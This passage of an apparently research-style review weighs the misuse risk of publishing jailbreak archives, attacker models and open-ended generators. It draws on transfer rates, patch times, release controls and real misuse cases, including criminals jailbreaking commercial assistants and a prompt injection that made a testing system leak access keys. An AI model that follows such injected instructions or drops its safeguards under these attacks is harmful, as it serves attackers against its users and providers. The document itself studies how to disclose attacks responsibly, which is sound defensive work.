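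The need for full access is a better argument, because it limits the attacks mainly to open-weight models. Someone who runs such a model can already remove its refusals by training, so a new attack adds little. The exception is when a company uses an open-weight model in its own service, for instance as a filter. An attacker can then develop attacks on a downloaded copy and try them on the company's service. An attacker also does not need a commercial agent to develop new attack programs. On random strings that the agents had not seen, the best program from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 0.24, about the same as the 0.26 for Claude's best program.

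### The argument from undirected search

Samvelyan and colleagues expected little misuse of Rainbow Teaming because it needs a lot of computing power and its search is undirected. If they are right, an open-ended attack generator is safer to publish than a method that targets a specific request.

The method used a lot of computing power. Each round takes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, and each call handles a batch of at least 16 prompts. A run of 2,000 rounds therefore makes at least 224,000 requests to language models, two of which had 70 billion parameters. Samvelyan and colleagues had 128 to 256 data-centre processors available, and a run typically took about two days.

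The Rainbow Teaming paper's own results cast doubt on the claim that its search is hard to aim. In a test on 100 specified harms, Rainbow Teaming covered 7 or 41, depending on the classifier. The lower figure supports the view that the method is poor at specific requests. But PAIR, which is designed for such requests, covered only 1 or 11 with the same mutator, even though it generated twice as many prompts. An attacker with only that mutator would have done better with Rainbow Teaming.

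Samvelyan and colleagues also limited the search to cyberattacks. They replaced the general risk categories with ten types of cyberattack tactic and ran it for 200 rounds, a tenth of the usual number. Every prompt in the resulting archives succeeded against four Llama models according to an automatic test, and 80% to 94% did according to human experts. These models are old, and help with a cyberattack in such a test can mean anything from general advice to working code. Still, whoever chooses the categories decides what the search looks for.

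The same is true of the scoring. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a version that uses the same grid of 10 risk categories and 10 attack styles but fills the cells with whole conversations. It scores each conversation mainly on whether it makes the target write malicious code, so the grid still provides variety while the score steers every cell towards that one goal.

Later versions also need less computing power. RainbowPlus, which Dang and colleagues released as open-source code in 2025, uses a mutator with 3 billion parameters and a judge with 1 billion. It finished 1,000 rounds in 4.8 and 10.8 hours against two of four small target models, faster than the team's own version of Rainbow Teaming. It was slower against the other two because it keeps and processes many more prompts. On HarmBench, which uses a fixed set of harmful requests, RainbowPlus averaged 1.45 hours and succeeded on 81.1% of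 requests across 12 models. Ten were small open-weight models, and the other two, from OpenAI, were much more resistant.

Samvelyan and colleagues withheld their code, but about a year after they first described the method, anyone could download a cheaper program built on the same idea. Withholding the code delayed others somewhat, but they were able to continue the work from the published outline.

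The code for an open-ended generator, which can fill a grid with 100 kinds of jailbreak, adds little for someone who wants a single forbidden answer, mainly because PAIR and TAP are already public and pursue one request at a time. It adds more for someone who wants many different working prompts, for example to sell them or to keep a supply ready as a company blocks the old ones.

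## How long, and on how many models, does a published attack work?

A published jailbreak stops working on a model only if the developer learns of it, can change the model or its filters, and does so. Even then, the next model may have the same weakness. Publication mostly affects whether the developer learns of the jailbreak, because developers can read a public archive as easily as attackers can.

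### How quickly providers can patch

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Attackers had publicly broken strong defences within hours of their release, so the researchers proposed watching for new attacks and repairing quickly, instead of trying to build an unbreakable model. They ran six kinds of attack against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind a filter that reads the user's prompt. For each kind of attack, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of a successful prompt, aimed at various harmful requests. The team then trained the filter on these imitations and on ordinary harmless questions.

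Training the filter on imitations of one example of each kind of attack cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new prompts of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions that the filter had not seen. Training it only on copies of the original examples left an average success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all the imitations. The filter refused only slightly more harmless questions than before. Text patterns written by a language model also worked well against the same kind of attack but did much worse against the altered versions.

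The experiment left out some difficulties of a real service. The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker was responding to the new filter. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how the filter learned might find ways around it.

Later work has made the repairs more automatic. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing filters stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks when the filters had not trained on that kind of attack. Its filter looks for prompts that differ from its training data and learns from them, and it blocked every attack in the test after a median of two updates.

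The best evidence from a working product is in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that the Chinese company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its commercial filter. When staff confirm a new threat, they give the system at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training examples, and the system retrains the filter. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In about two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, which included new harmful topics as well as jailbreaks. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data.

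These times exclude the wait before anyone notices the attack. Publication can shorten that wait, because Sangfor's staff look for new jailbreaks in recent research papers and security forums, as well as in customer reports and their own tests. The company also judged its own success, but Ming and colleagues tested the filter on independent versions of three published attacks and found that it handled them well.

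Each update to the filter helped mainly against the threat it targeted. On one jailbreak technique, the original filter scored 58 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed attacks and harmless messages wrongly blocked. After five updates for other threats, including two other jailbreak techniques, it scored 69. The sixth update, which trained the filter on this technique, raised the score to 97. A provider that has blocked most of the techniques in an archive may therefore still be vulnerable to the rest.

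Other companies publish less about their repair times. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them from US government testers. The testers had combined these software flaws with an attack on the AI itself, so the case is weak evidence of how fast a company can repair an ordinary jailbreak. OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute on biological misuse took longer. From May to August 2025 the two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, retrained its filters or corrected how it enforced its rules. Towards the end, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings.

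A repair can also introduce a new fault or fail to take effect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes filters for blocking universal jailbreaks, reports that bugs in the surrounding software can create jailbreaks. It also warns that developers who test only with generated attacks may fit their filters too closely to a limited set of cases, and recommends that people regularly attack the updated system by hand.

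### When nobody patches

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, FAR.AI, May 2026) reported that a public jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged, and every time, on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers tested it on DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter. The prompt had circulated on social media, which gave DeepSeek a chance to fix the fault but did not ensure that it would.

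FAR.AI had a different experience with OpenAI and Google. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the two companies made fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro after FAR.AI tested GPT-5 and disclosed its own benchmark. FAR.AI does not list the fixes there, so they may have addressed easier problems. Still, the same public prompt could stop working much sooner on one company's models than on another's.

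DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, so its maker cannot repair the copies that people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

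Casper and colleagues add that anyone with a model's weights can easily switch off filters that are separate from the model. The same is true of all five defences that Peng and colleagues compared, which screen the user's prompt or add text to it.

### How far attacks carry to other models

How long an attack stays useful also depends on how many models it works on. Samvelyan and colleagues took archives of prompts that Rainbow Teaming had built against one model and tried them on others. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded, meaning that Llama Guard classified at least one of four answers as harmful.

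| Archive built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, an archive kept about half its success rate on another model, but the results ranged from 1% to 93%. Prompts transferred better from the more resistant Llama models to Mistral and Vicuna than in the other direction. An archive's success rate on its own target is a poor guide to how dangerous it is elsewhere. The Mistral archive had the highest rate on its own target, at 96%, but mostly failed on the Llama models and GPT-4o. The Llama 3 archive had the lowest rate on its own target, at 90%, but worked on GPT-4o two-thirds of the time. If this pattern holds for newer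 models, archives built against well-defended models need the most care before release.

Fang and colleagues made a broader comparison with the 30 attacks that their AI agents had rebuilt from papers. They ran every attack on ten models with the same harmful requests and judge. The average success rate ranged from 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B to 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Twenty of the 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more models. However, several of the models were old, which probably made the attacks look more general than they would be today.

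A few attacks can also work very well on a model even when the average success rate is low. On GPT-5.1 the average was 29.5%, but six attacks never succeeded and the best one succeeded 94% of the time. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never succeeded, while one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%. Someone with the whole collection needs only one attack that works, so the highest success rate is a better measure of the misuse risk added by publishing a collection than the average is.

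An attack's age did not reliably predict whether it would work. The attack that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B first appeared in February 2025, about six months before OpenAI released the model. An attack from October 2024 succeeded 78% of the time on GPT-5.1, which came out about a year later, while an attack from June 2025 never succeeded on that model. Fang and colleagues used the original papers' settings rather than adapting the attacks to each model, so their results show roughly what a person could achieve by running published attacks as they are. Someone who adjusted the attacks might do better.

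### What the next model inherits

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked which stage determines the jailbreaks that work on a model.

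The researchers started with 75 small models, three pretrained on each of 25 data mixtures. The three models for each mixture differed in their random starting values and the order of their training text. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model and compared pairs of models prompt by prompt. The table shows the average results for three kinds of pair.

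| Measure | Same pretraining run | Different run, same data | Different run, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two models' non-refusal rates on each prompt | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Share of prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model and also did so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Success of one model's most effective tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

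A new pretraining run changed the results much more than a new order of safety examples did. It also changed which of the 91 attack templates worked best. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

The last row of the table matters more for the question of release than the ranking does. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. An attacker with a large archive does not need the best prompt to stay the best, as long as enough of the strong ones still work. The results from Chang and colleagues are therefore a good reason to test every new model separately, but little reason to expect a new pretraining run to make an old archive useless.

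The models in this experiment had at most 1 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, so it put the jailbreaks' average success rate at 52.8%, compared with the researchers' corrected estimate of 27.8%. When they labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, results for models from the same run still agreed more than results for models from different runs.

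The experiment suggests that when a company builds several versions of a model from one pretraining run, a jailbreak found on one will probably work on the others until the company trains against it or blocks it with a filter. The experiment did not test a patch, because every model in the main comparison received the same safety data.

### Old prompts, permanent copies and new searches

When a provider responds quickly, publishing a jailbreak prompt increases the number of people who use it but may shorten the time it works. In an invented example, 1,000 people a day each use a published prompt once, and the provider blocks it after three days, for a total of 3,000 uses. Without publication, 20 people might have found the prompt themselves and used it once a day for 150 days before the provider noticed, which is also 3,000 uses. With real numbers, the comparison could go either way. Publication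 looks worse the fewer attackers already had the prompt or would have found it themselves.

The total number of uses is a reasonable measure only when each use does limited harm. Peng and colleagues thought rapid repair would work best when misuse takes many exchanges, because the developer then has time to notice. If a single answer could cause great harm, even a three-day wait for a repair would be too long. An archive of prompts that elicit insults is therefore easier to justify than one of prompts that elicit help with weapons, even if providers would patch both equally fast.

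A patch can't permanently stop a prompt from working on an open-weight model. The danger may still decline as the model ages, because it does not improve and most users eventually move to better ones, unless the prompt also works on those newer models, as the DeepSeek jailbreak did. The lasting harm comes mainly from people who lack the skill to retrain the model to stop refusing.

A generator can still find working attacks even after a company patches a model it serves. After Samvelyan and colleagues trained a model on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, a new run still found prompts that worked in 39% of the archive's categories. Searching for attacks can also be faster than repairing the model. RainbowPlus finished a run against one small model in 4.8 hours, while a repair with Sangfor's system takes at least 16 hours, including the time staff spend confirming the threat. The small model had no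 filter and no company monitoring it, so a search against a commercial service would probably take longer and find less.

Searching for jailbreaks on a commercial service also exposes the attacker. According to OpenAI, a malicious user who set off as many warnings as the UK testers did would probably be banned. An attacker can avoid most of this exposure by searching on a downloaded model first, then trying only the resulting prompts on the service. The Llama 3 archive contained only 100 prompts and worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time. Newer services may resist such transferred prompts much better, but their providers would see far fewer warnings than during a full search.

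## Have malicious users taken up published attacks?

Malicious users do copy jailbreaks they find in public. In the few cases where the source is known, the jailbreak came from a freely shared prompt, a criminal forum or the attacker's own work. There seems to be no published case of harm traced to an attacker model, open-ended generator or jailbreak archive released by researchers. This is limited reassurance because investigators rarely report where an attacker learned a method, and trained attackers such as Slingshot have been public for less than a year.

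### State-linked hackers and public prompts

The most direct evidence comes from Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which covers how government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries used the company's chatbot, Gemini. They mostly used it for ordinary tasks such as fixing code, translating and researching targets. In a handful of cases, hackers pasted in a public jailbreak prompt and added their own request, for example for basic ransomware. These attempts failed. One group got a routine piece of code this way, but Gemini refused the follow-up request. The group tried a different public prompt, was refused again and gave up. Other hackers rephrased or repeated their requests, also without success.

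Google started from accounts it had already linked to known groups, so it could have seen successful jailbreaks as well as failed ones. It would have missed groups it had not identified, and it was judging its own product. The prompts also may not have come from research, since the example Google printed is from one person's collection on GitHub.

Google (2025) reported in November that attackers had begun using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour. By February, Google (2026) had still seen no government-backed group directly attack a leading model or AI product, although private companies often tried to copy Google's models by collecting their answers. State-linked hackers were therefore using AI for more serious purposes but, as far as Google could tell, were not putting much effort into defeating the AI's safeguards.

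People were already publicly sharing jailbreaks in large numbers, without help from automated attackers, before researchers built open-ended generators. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and sorted them into 131 families. It found 28 user accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

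Researchers have drawn heavily on attacks invented by ordinary users. Jiang and colleagues took the tactics for WildJailbreak from real conversations between users and chatbots, and FAR.AI took most of its 67 building blocks from public sources. For collections like these, researchers added sorting and testing. The testing can still help an attacker, who would otherwise have to try many prompts to find one that works.

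### Criminal forums and paid services

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. One case that fits this description is that of a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim. According to Cyber Security News' *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude*, citing the security company Cato Networks, Trim appeared on a Russian-language crime forum on March 13, 2026, and shared methods that supposedly bypassed Claude Opus's safeguards. In *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

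Antipov (2026) reports in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* that other criminals then began testing the method and passing it on. It therefore spread from one criminal to others through a forum. Trim may have learned parts of it from published work, but nobody appears to have shown this.

Forum posts can also serve as advertisements, so their claims need checking. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) includes a June post by a Russian-speaking user who claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's restrictions on security topics within a day of the model's release. FAR.AI tested the same model in July and found no universal jailbreak, but the forum user may have found a narrower one.

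Some sellers on the dark web pass off ordinary models as AI made for hacking, and buyers overpay for models that still have their safeguards, according to experts cited in *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), from the Russian business newspaper Ведомости. Ordinary subscriptions cost $20 to $50, according to CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar fraud, in which a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent requests to a different model, and stole the customers' login details.

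Counting advertisements would therefore exaggerate how many working jailbreaks criminals have. But the frauds suggest that some buyers can't tell a working product from a fake one. A research archive could help those buyers because it is free and lists tested prompts, often with a success rate for each model.

### Boko Haram's training sessions

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. The reports come from a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the findings in detail.

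Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State told Juelich that foreign operatives had held repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and showed commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak chatbots. When a chatbot refused a request, trained members could ask the trainers for help or switch to another account. Former members of the rival faction also described AI training by different jihadist contacts.

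The interviews are good evidence that such training took place, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. Both factions restricted access to the tools, so some interviewees may have been repeating what they had heard. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by small units. Juelich did not measure how much AI had contributed or assess whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards.

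Published accounts attribute the methods to the trainers but don't identify where the trainers got them. The trainers may have started from public prompts, which were easy to find by 2023. A published archive would be of little use to a group that can call a trainer whenever a chatbot refuses, but more useful to a sympathiser working alone without one.

### Attackers who make their own jailbreaks

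Some attackers devise their own jailbreaks, which does not always take much skill. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian speaker who posed as an American veteran on Telegram to defraud his followers. He persuaded a Gemini assistant in stages to stop refusing his requests, and its saved notes carried the effect into later sessions. He then used it to write posts, manage servers and guess passwords. He broke into 29 website administrator accounts and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets, but seems to have made little money overall.

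Trend Micro considered him a low-skilled criminal and did not link his jailbreak to any published material. He succeeded with Gemini where the state-linked hackers in Google's 2025 study had failed. The cases are hard to compare because they involved different products and times, but persistence may have mattered more than technical ability. The hackers pasted in a prompt and soon gave up, while he kept working on the same assistant. If a low-skilled criminal can jailbreak a product, publishing a prompt that works on it adds less risk than it would if jailbreaking took expertise.

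Check Point Research (2026) describes another case, in which Claude first refused to help with an intrusion and the attacker got past the refusals with a long reference sheet for security testers. Such sheets are general guides to breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission. The sheet was not written as a jailbreak, so rules about publishing jailbreaks would probably not have covered it.

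Better-equipped attackers can search for methods automatically. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find which ones would make the model reveal its hidden reasoning. The company wanted this text to train its own models. Claude rejected the vast majority of the requests, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger operation. It had in effect built a private archive of attacks. Anthropic does not report where the techniques came from.

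Criminals have also used prompt injection, which RL-Hammer, PISmith and PIPETTE automate. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal inserted malicious instructions into an AI company's automated testing system, causing it to reveal the credentials it held, including access keys for several AI services. The same attacker then targeted about 30 AI companies in four days with similar techniques. Anthropic does not connect the case to any published attacker model, but it shows that criminals can profit from prompt injection and are willing to repeat a successful attack on a large scale. A released attacker model could make such repetition easier, since it can adapt its wording to each new target.

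### Misuse without a jailbreak

Much of the misuse in Anthropic's account did not depend on getting past a refusal. A Chinese app company used Claude to play thousands of fake people on dating apps, with instructions that looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. An operator building an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording.

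Other users switched models. One service gave life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the service sent it to a competitor's model. A researcher working on bird flu used Claude models with weaker safeguards because Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, and it estimated that the weaker models gave them limited help. Still, a blocked user often has easier options than searching the literature for a jailbreak.

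Open-weight models make switching even easier. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Malbear Labs found that a jailbroken DeepSeek agent had spent two weeks attacking a telecommunications company. FAR.AI had shown in May that a widely shared jailbreak worked every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the attacker may not have needed to invent anything. But an attacker who runs an open-weight model can also train it to stop refusing, so the use of a DeepSeek model is weak evidence of demand for published prompts.

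### What company reports miss

AI companies know more about misuse than anyone else, but each company sees mainly what happens on its own service. Nobody monitors a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home. Investigators are therefore least likely to see misuse on downloaded models, which are also where published prompts keep working longest.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic notes that it publishes the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often attackers use jailbreaks or whether this has changed since researchers began releasing trained attackers. Companies also have more interest in showing that they catch offenders than in publicising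 cases in which their safeguards failed.

The origin of a method is even harder to establish. In its chapters on hacking, influence operations, biology and fraud, Anthropic does not link any jailbreak to published research, but it rarely discusses where attackers found their methods at all. Suppose that attackers in five out of ten cases had used material released by researchers, and that investigators could identify such a source only one time in 20. The chance that they would trace none of the ten cases to research would be

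(1 − 0.5 × 0.05)<sup>10</sup> = 0.975<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.78

or about 78%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a lack of traced cases is weak evidence when investigators seldom find the source.

Companies could improve the evidence by comparing the prompts they block with public archives. This would find people who copied a prompt word for word, as the hackers in Google's study did, but fewer who reworded one. It would probably miss anyone using a trained attacker or a generator, because those programs write new prompts each time. The absence of known cases is therefore better evidence about archives than about trained attackers and generators.

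### Software flaws and free hacking tools

Computer security has a longer record, because researchers have published software flaws for decades and attacks on those flaws often leave traces on victims' machines. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. But the total volume of attacks did not change, so full disclosure seems to have made attacks happen earlier without adding to them.

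An earlier study of a different question found a much larger change around disclosure. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records of files downloaded on 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on a flaw grew by up to 100,000 times. Some attackers had already known of the flaws, but secrecy had kept many others from learning of them.

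The second study compares the same flaws before and after disclosure, so it can't show what would have happened if nobody had disclosed them. Attackers might have kept sharing the flaws privately or switched to different ones. Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison of two kinds of disclosure is closer to the choice a research group faces. If the same is true of jailbreaks, full publication would mainly give attackers a head start, which would matter most when a provider is slow to repair its model.

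But attackers may be able to use a published jailbreak for longer than a software flaw, because a jailbreak is harder to fix fully and may work on several companies' models, while most software flaws affect a single product. However, many software users take months to install a patch, and served models avoid that delay.

Trained attacker models and attack generators resemble free hacking tools more than single flaws. Google compares the value of AI for skilled hackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, which both security testers and criminals use. The best recent evidence on such tools concerns PentAGI, a publicly available program in which AI agents carry out the steps of a computer attack. Anthropic found that a financially motivated criminal and a lone political activist had used public programs of this kind, and that several operations ran on them or on modified versions.

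The activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist's own tools and stolen access keys also contributed, so the public program cannot account for the whole result. Anthropic does not estimate what either attacker would have achieved without the program.

Criminals' use of PentAGI shows that some of them download free AI attack programs and put them to work. The hacking agents that Happe and Cito audited, 39% of which came with public code, closely resemble these programs. PentAGI attacks computer systems and does not write jailbreaks, however, so its use does not prove that criminals will adopt released attacker models. A trained attacker model is less obviously attractive to a criminal because it produces only a prompt, and the criminal still needs a model that can do something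 useful once its safeguards fail. Demand for released attacker models may therefore depend on how much better well-protected commercial models are than open-weight models, which anyone can modify.

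## Can a release reach defenders without reaching everyone?

A research group can restrict who gets its material or hold back the parts that are easiest to misuse. These restrictions are worthwhile only if they hinder malicious users more than honest ones, and there is little direct evidence that they do. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people re-upload gated attack datasets, or a test of how carefully owners check applicants. The available evidence covers how access controls work and how easily people can get similar material without going through them.

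### Licences and click-through gates

The mildest restriction is a licence on material that anyone can download. Responsible AI Licenses, for example, forbid certain harmful uses of a model or dataset. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories use them. An owner can act against a known company that breaks such terms, but has little chance against an anonymous person who copies a prompt.

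Honest users follow licences, sometimes to the detriment of their research, but an attacker would have no reason to. In *Fool's Gold*, a Microsoft study of a defence for open-weight models, Russinovich (2026) kept a set of weapons-related prompts out of the training data because the set's licence allowed only evaluation.

A click-through gate records who downloaded the material. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, the owner of a dataset can make users request access. According to the site's guide to *Gated datasets*, approval is automatic unless the owner changes the setting, so anyone who shares their contact details gets in. Gates on models often require only a username and email address, although some owners ask for more, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). *SynthForensics* (2026), a collection of deepfake videos, combines automatic approval with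 terms of use and a non-commercial licence. Owners can later withdraw a user's access, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, but this does not delete copies the user has already downloaded.

Such a gate will rarely stop a person willing to give a false name, but it does slow bulk copying. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) counts such gates among the few obstacles available. That review covered 13 collections of prompts that ask models for malicious code, including Zou and colleagues' list and *JailbreakBench*. Researchers had released all 13 without a gate, and five had no explicit licence on their main public page.

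One approved user can also defeat a gate by reposting the files, and this becomes more likely as more defenders are admitted. If each user had a 0.5% chance of reposting, an invented figure, the chance of at least one repost would be about 10% with 20 users and 87% with 400. The closest real evidence comes from open-weight models, where Russinovich reports that copies with their refusals removed appear within days of nearly every popular release. Many of these models' licences allow modified copies, so this does not show that people break rules, but it shows how quickly volunteers repost material they want to share.

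Stricter terms can exclude defenders. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents 213 test cases in which several add-ons for an AI agent look harmless separately but cause harm together. Existing scanners that check one add-on at a time approved 87% to 94% of the altered ones. The paper describes an access agreement that forbids redistribution and commercial reuse, and the researchers give marketplace operators time to respond. If the ban on commercial reuse covers product testing, it would exclude scanner companies, which have an obvious use for the data. The paper's first page also gives a GitHub address for the code and data without mentioning the agreement, so it is unclear how much the agreement covers.

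### Release on request

An owner can instead read each application and decide. This gives more control than an automatic gate, but it takes staff time, and an honest applicant may wait indefinitely because the owner has no deadline. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of the filters that companies place around language models, gates access to all four of its datasets. Its creators consider the dataset of the models' harmful answers the most sensitive. They also trained a small add-on model to rewrite prompts but did not release it, even behind the gate.

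Diao and colleagues planned to approve access only for safety research, but they do not explain how they would check an applicant's purpose, which is easy to misstate and hard to verify. Wrongly rejecting a defender could withhold useful training data. When the group trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of its prompts, the success rate of its hardest prompts fell from 70.37% to 0.37%. The rate for another attack program's prompts fell from 44.55% to 19.35%, although a third program's prompts, which had rarely worked before, succeeded slightly more often.

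A malicious person whose application fails can turn to a public model instead. Diao and colleagues replaced their large attacker model with Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download. From a batch of 50,000, it produced 4,512 prompts that their scoring model rated as highly effective, compared with 1,944 for the large one. The review process therefore mostly delays such a person by the time needed to pick out the effective prompts.

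### Redaction and selected targets

Redaction, which means publishing the material with the dangerous parts removed, works well for examples in a paper. *Fool's Gold* includes harmful answers with the correct details blacked out, so a reader can see what kind of answer the model gave without learning how to carry out the procedure. Redaction works less well for data that other people need to use. A developer can't train a filter on a prompt whose working part is missing, and a prompt published without its answer may still get the same answer from the model, as with Li and colleagues' human jailbreaks.

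Researchers can also redact the names of the models they attacked. MLCommons did this in October 2025 with version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark and also withheld the wording of the attacks, citing the norms of computer security. Without the names, attackers can't tell which model is weakest, but neither can customers who want to avoid it.

Another option is to publish only attacks on open-weight or outdated models, as Nellessen and Kachman did with their agent conversations. This protects commercial services only if the attacks do not transfer to them. Diao and colleagues selected their prompts with small open-weight models, yet the hardest ones usually worked on GPT-4o too. Attacks on outdated models can transfer too, as when a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. A group that chooses this option should first try the prompts on current commercial models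 and withhold those that work. Even then, the people who run the open-weight models bear the risk, and researchers who study commercial models get little from the release.

### Hosted testing

A group with a trained attacker could keep the weights on its own computers and run the attacker for other people. A developer would connect a model, and the host would return a score and perhaps some examples of failures. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes a similar arrangement for the AILuminate safety benchmark, which uses fixed prompts instead of an attacker model.

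| AILuminate test | Prompts | Judge | Can results be published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, under an open licence | Open-source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under MLCommons' own licence | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | The same number, under the same licence | Private to MLCommons | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | Private to MLCommons | Yes |

A small company can practise on the first two levels without sending its model's answers to anyone, but it depends on MLCommons for the official test, the only one whose results it can publish. Hosted testing is also a poor substitute for releasing data, because a developer that sees only a score has nothing to train on.

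The host of an attacker model can't fully hide its prompts, because the model under test has to receive them and whoever runs that model can save them. Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models in version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark, partly because this let them control whether anyone kept the prompts. Customers could also use the attacker's output to train a copy, much as companies have tried to copy Gemini by collecting its answers. The host would need to limit how many prompts each customer receives. It would also need proof that the customer controls the target, or people could use the service to attack somebody else's model.

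### How MLCommons decides what to publish

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is the most detailed example of a partial release. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) introduced a public method for classifying jailbreaks by how they work. Version 1.0 of the benchmark, published in October, applied this method to eight named open-weight models. It used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm.

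Maple and colleagues list five things to consider before a release, which are the severity of the weakness, whether the attack transfers to other models, whether people could use it on a large scale, whether the developer can patch the weakness, and the possible consequences. A universal jailbreak for several open-weight models raises concern on nearly all of these, while a prompt that makes one company's chatbot write insults raises little concern on most. They also ask whether the information only documents a weakness or greatly reduces the effort, skill or resources an attacker needs. They give no weights or thresholds, so two groups could apply the same list and decide differently.

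Because nobody can take back a published result, they judged each release by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. For each type of harm, they also considered factors such as whether the content has a lawful use, how skilled the likely attackers are, and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials. A recipe helps attackers more when they mainly lack information. The table shows the results.

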